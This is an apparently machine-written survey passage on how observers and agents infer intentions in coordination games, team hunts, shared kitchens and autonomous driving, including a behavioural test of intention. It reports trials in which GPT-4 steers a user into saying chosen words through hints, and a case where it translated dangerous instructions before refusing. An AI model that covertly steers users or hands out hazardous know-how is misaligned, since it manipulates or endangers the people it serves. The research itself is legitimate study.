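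Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on people in two coordination games and two social dilemmas. About 50 pairs played each game for 30 rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. The table shows the correlation between how often each pair reached their goals together and how often the model predicted they would. It also shows results for versions of the model with only one mode.

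| Game | Both modes | Competitive only | Cooperative only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordination game | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Second coordination game | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| First social dilemma | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Second social dilemma | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The full model is given a pair's earlier rounds before it predicts the next one, which probably accounts for part of its high correlations. The gap between the versions is more informative, and it is largest in the social dilemmas, where a player has most reason to work out whether the other is cooperating. But the experiment measured how people play, and a model can predict play well without matching what an observer would say the players intended.

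### Who is teamed with whom

With three agents, an observer also has to work out who is on whose side. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, represent the possible answers by combining three operations:

- *Joint planning* finds the best plan for a team, as if one agent controlled all its members.
- *Best response* finds the best plan for one agent.
- *Replacement* fixes some agents' policies and treats them as part of the surroundings, which leaves a smaller game for the others.

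For example, the observer can model Ann as responding to a team of Bob and Carol, who have planned together against a naive version of Ann. Such nesting has no limit in principle, so the observer has to cap its depth or give deeper structures lower priors.

Shum and colleagues tested the method on a *stag hunt* with three hunters, two stags and two hares. The hunters and stags move simultaneously, while the hares stay put. A hare is worth 1 to the hunter who catches it. A stag is worth 20, shared among the hunters who catch it, and at least two hunters must enter its square together to catch it. The game ends at the first catch.

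Thirty-seven people watched nine scenes and rated, at three points in each, how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. This gave 81 average ratings to compare with the model, which started with equal priors for all structures of the simplest depth. The model recognised scenes with a team of three, a team of two and no team, often from a single move. It also tracked changes in the hunters' intentions. In one scene, two hunters seem to be cornering a stag until one of them turns to a hare at the last moment, and both the model's estimate of cooperation and the participants' ratings quickly fell.

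The model's judgements were usually more confident than the participants', but in one scene the participants identified a team sooner. Raising the prior for cooperation brought the model closer to their ratings in that scene. The model also matched people's ratings better when it averaged over all the structures than when it used only the most probable one, which suggests that people keep several possibilities in mind.

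In a second experiment, participants predicted each hunter's next move. The model's predictions correlated with theirs at above 0.7. The model did better than one in which hunters respond to one another but never plan jointly, so people seem to treat joint planning as a separate possibility.

These results show that the model's inferences match onlookers' judgements, which may themselves be wrong about what agents intend. Teams were also easy to spot in these scenes because hunters who cooperate converge on the same stag. An observer could identify teams fairly well just by noting who moves towards whom. Shum and colleagues propose further scenes with doors and blocked paths, where this shortcut would fail.

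### Inferring a partner's task while acting

During a joint task, an agent has to infer its partner's intention and choose its own action at the same time. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method for this called *Bayesian Delegation* and tests it in simulated kitchens where agents chop, plate and deliver food. The agents move simultaneously, cannot communicate and do not see each other's plans.

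Each agent assigns probabilities to the ways of dividing up the work. With two agents and two tasks, there are four ways, two in which they take different tasks and two in which they share one. The prior favours allocations that the agents can finish quickly. After each step, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and acts on the most likely allocation. If that allocation gives the agents different tasks, the agent responds to what it expects the others to do. If they share a task, it plans for all of them and does its own part.

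The agent infers its own task, like everyone else's, from the actions that all the agents can see, and ignores its private knowledge of what it meant to do. This gives the agents the same evidence and helps their beliefs converge, although differences in how each one plans can still lead them to different conclusions.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with four simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with 20 runs of each. The table gives the average number of steps needed when all agents in a kitchen used the same method. Each run was limited to 100 steps.

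| Method | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same prior, but no updating | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Updating from equal priors | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Never sharing a task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Doing whatever is quickest for oneself | 71.1 | 75.9 |

Updating saved only about 2 steps with two agents, where most of the advantage came from a sensible prior, but about 7 steps with three. When agents worked with partners that used different methods, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps across its partners, hardly better than the 48.8 for agents that updated from equal priors. The ability to infer intentions therefore helps an agent less when its partner lacks it.

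Forty-five people also watched six scenes from the kitchens and judged which task each agent was doing. Their judgements agreed better with Bayesian Delegation than with the alternatives. In one scene, an agent carries a tomato to the counter, perhaps to put it on a plate or to free its hands for the lettuce. The agent's next few steps make one of these explanations much more likely. Ann makes only a single choice at the load, so an observer has no later steps to judge from.

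More recent work has applied such inference to robots. Schweppe and Schmuck (2025), in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction*, consider a robot that has to enter a region while another robot may be about to leave it. The first robot assigns probabilities to the other's possible moves, plans a path for each and blends the paths according to those probabilities. Schweppe and Schmuck tested the controller on robots and in a driving simulation. But they use "intent" to mean a discrete action, such as leaving the region, so the robot infers the other's next action rather than its goal. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) instead combines inverse planning with language models.

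All these methods need much more computation as groups grow, because the number of possible team structures and allocations rises quickly. Shum and colleagues suggest that for large groups, observers may have to ignore individual minds or rely on visible signs of membership, such as dress, at the risk of bias.

### Closeness to the maximum

When an autonomous car hits a pedestrian, an investigator may want to know only whether the car's behaviour was directed at that one event. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, proposed a measure for such cases, which Cano Córdoba's thesis *Towards Responsible AI* also uses. Let P be the probability that the agent's policy leads to the event. Let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities among the policies under comparison. The measure has two parts:

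- intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)
- scope of agency = P_max − P_min

The quotient is 1 if the agent did all it could to bring the event about and 0 if it did all it could to prevent it. The scope measures how much the agent's choice mattered. A high quotient is evidence of intention only if the scope is large enough. For a sequence of situations, the investigator averages the quotients, giving more weight to those with a larger scope. If the result is unclear, the investigator examines similar situations, for example with a slower car or a pedestrian who is visible earlier. The investigator must also exclude unrealistic policies from the comparison, such as stopping on an empty road.

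The model treats other agents as part of the environment. Ann's lifting maximizes both the probability that the load rises and the probability that she lifts alone, so her quotient is 1 for both events. But if Bob lifts with probability 0.3, the scope is 0.3 for the load rising and 0.7 for Ann lifting alone. An investigator who requires a scope of at least 0.5 would find evidence that she intended to lift alone and fail, but too little evidence that she intended the load to rise.

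Changes in Bob's reliability correct this. Suppose Ann lifts on a day when he is 90% likely to lift and stands still on a day when he is 10% likely to. Weighted by scope, the quotient for the load's rise is (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, and for Ann lifting alone it is (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0)/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1. Both events have an average scope of 0.5, but their quotients differ, so now only the rise looks intended.

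P_max also depends on what we assume about Bob's policy. Suppose again that he in fact lifts with probability 0.3 and that Ann lifts.

| Policies under comparison | P_max for the rise | Ann's quotient | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's, with Bob's policy fixed | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Every combination of Ann's and Bob's | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

The second comparison lowers Ann's quotient because Bob is unreliable, even though she did everything she could. It is a reasonable measure for the pair, but not for her. If Bob adapted his policy to hers and lifted whenever her policy was to lift, then P, P_max, her quotient and the scope would all be 1. As in a structural causal game, one has to state whether Bob's policy can respond to Ann's before interpreting the quotient.

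Even with Bob's policy fixed, the investigator must choose between his real policy and the one Ann expects. In Hi-Lo, suppose Ann believes that Bob will play Lo with probability 0.9, so she plays Lo to match him. In fact, he plays Hi with probability 0.9. Her choice then gives a match a probability of 0.1, when Hi would have given it 0.9. Her quotient for a match is 0, which under this method is evidence that she was *not* aiming for one. If we use her belief instead, the quotient is 1. Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow for agents' inaccurate models of others by accepting quotients somewhat below 1. This covers small errors but not one as large as Ann's.

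### Guaranteeing the outcome and watching what changes

The behavioural test of Ward and colleagues does not require knowing an agent's payoffs or beliefs. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent's policy changes. If the policy changes, and guaranteeing anything less would not have changed it, the agent intended that outcome.

Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their formal definition of intention under two conditions. The agent must choose an optimal policy under every intervention, and depart from the alternative policy only when this makes it strictly better off. The second condition deals with ties. If a guarantee made standing still exactly as good as lifting, an agent who kept lifting out of habit would fail the behavioural test despite intending the rise under the formal definition.

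The test can also produce false positives, because anything that responds to an intervention counts as having an intention. Ward and colleagues therefore consider the test more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

Ward and colleagues first apply their test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was placed directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. Another agent had trained with coins in many places. It no longer headed for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so by the test it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues note that checking every smaller set of outcomes, as their definition requires, is not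 feasible.

Their 2024 paper also describes trials on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They changed the prompt so that some outcome had already occurred and checked whether the meaning of the answer changed:

- A user who suspected a heart attack asked about taking aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, it answered the question about aspirin instead. This is evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help.
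- The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user said the word, and gave none if the user had already said it. If the user said "apple", it kept hinting, so it did not intend "apple".
- In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, moved on to "banana". By the test, it intended the intermediate step too.

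These demonstrations use single conversations, so they do not show how often GPT-4 would respond the same way. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how far a language model meets the theorem's conditions.

One trial gave a result that looks like a false positive. GPT-4 translated a text containing dangerous instructions when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to do what the text described. Because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the test, applied literally, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to give the user dangerous knowledge.

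Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions' purpose until the added sentence made it explicit. If so, it resembles Chisholm's driver, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and the test is wrong. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the explicit mention shifted the balance between its goals of being helpful and avoiding harm. If so, it may have given the user the knowledge intentionally.

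On either reading, the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and named the subject. A control prompt could name the subject without saying that the user already had the knowledge. If GPT-4 refused that request too, naming the subject could explain its change of behaviour without the guarantee.

An experimenter who used the test on agents that choose simultaneously would need similar controls. If Ann hears that the load will rise whenever Bob lifts, she may take this as a hint that he is likely to lift. And if Bob hears it too, Ann may change her action because she expects him to change his. The experimenter should tell only one agent at a time, without changing the stated probability that the other will lift. With these precautions, a team reasoner who wants the load raised will stop lifting, while an agent who lifts for exercise will keep lifting.
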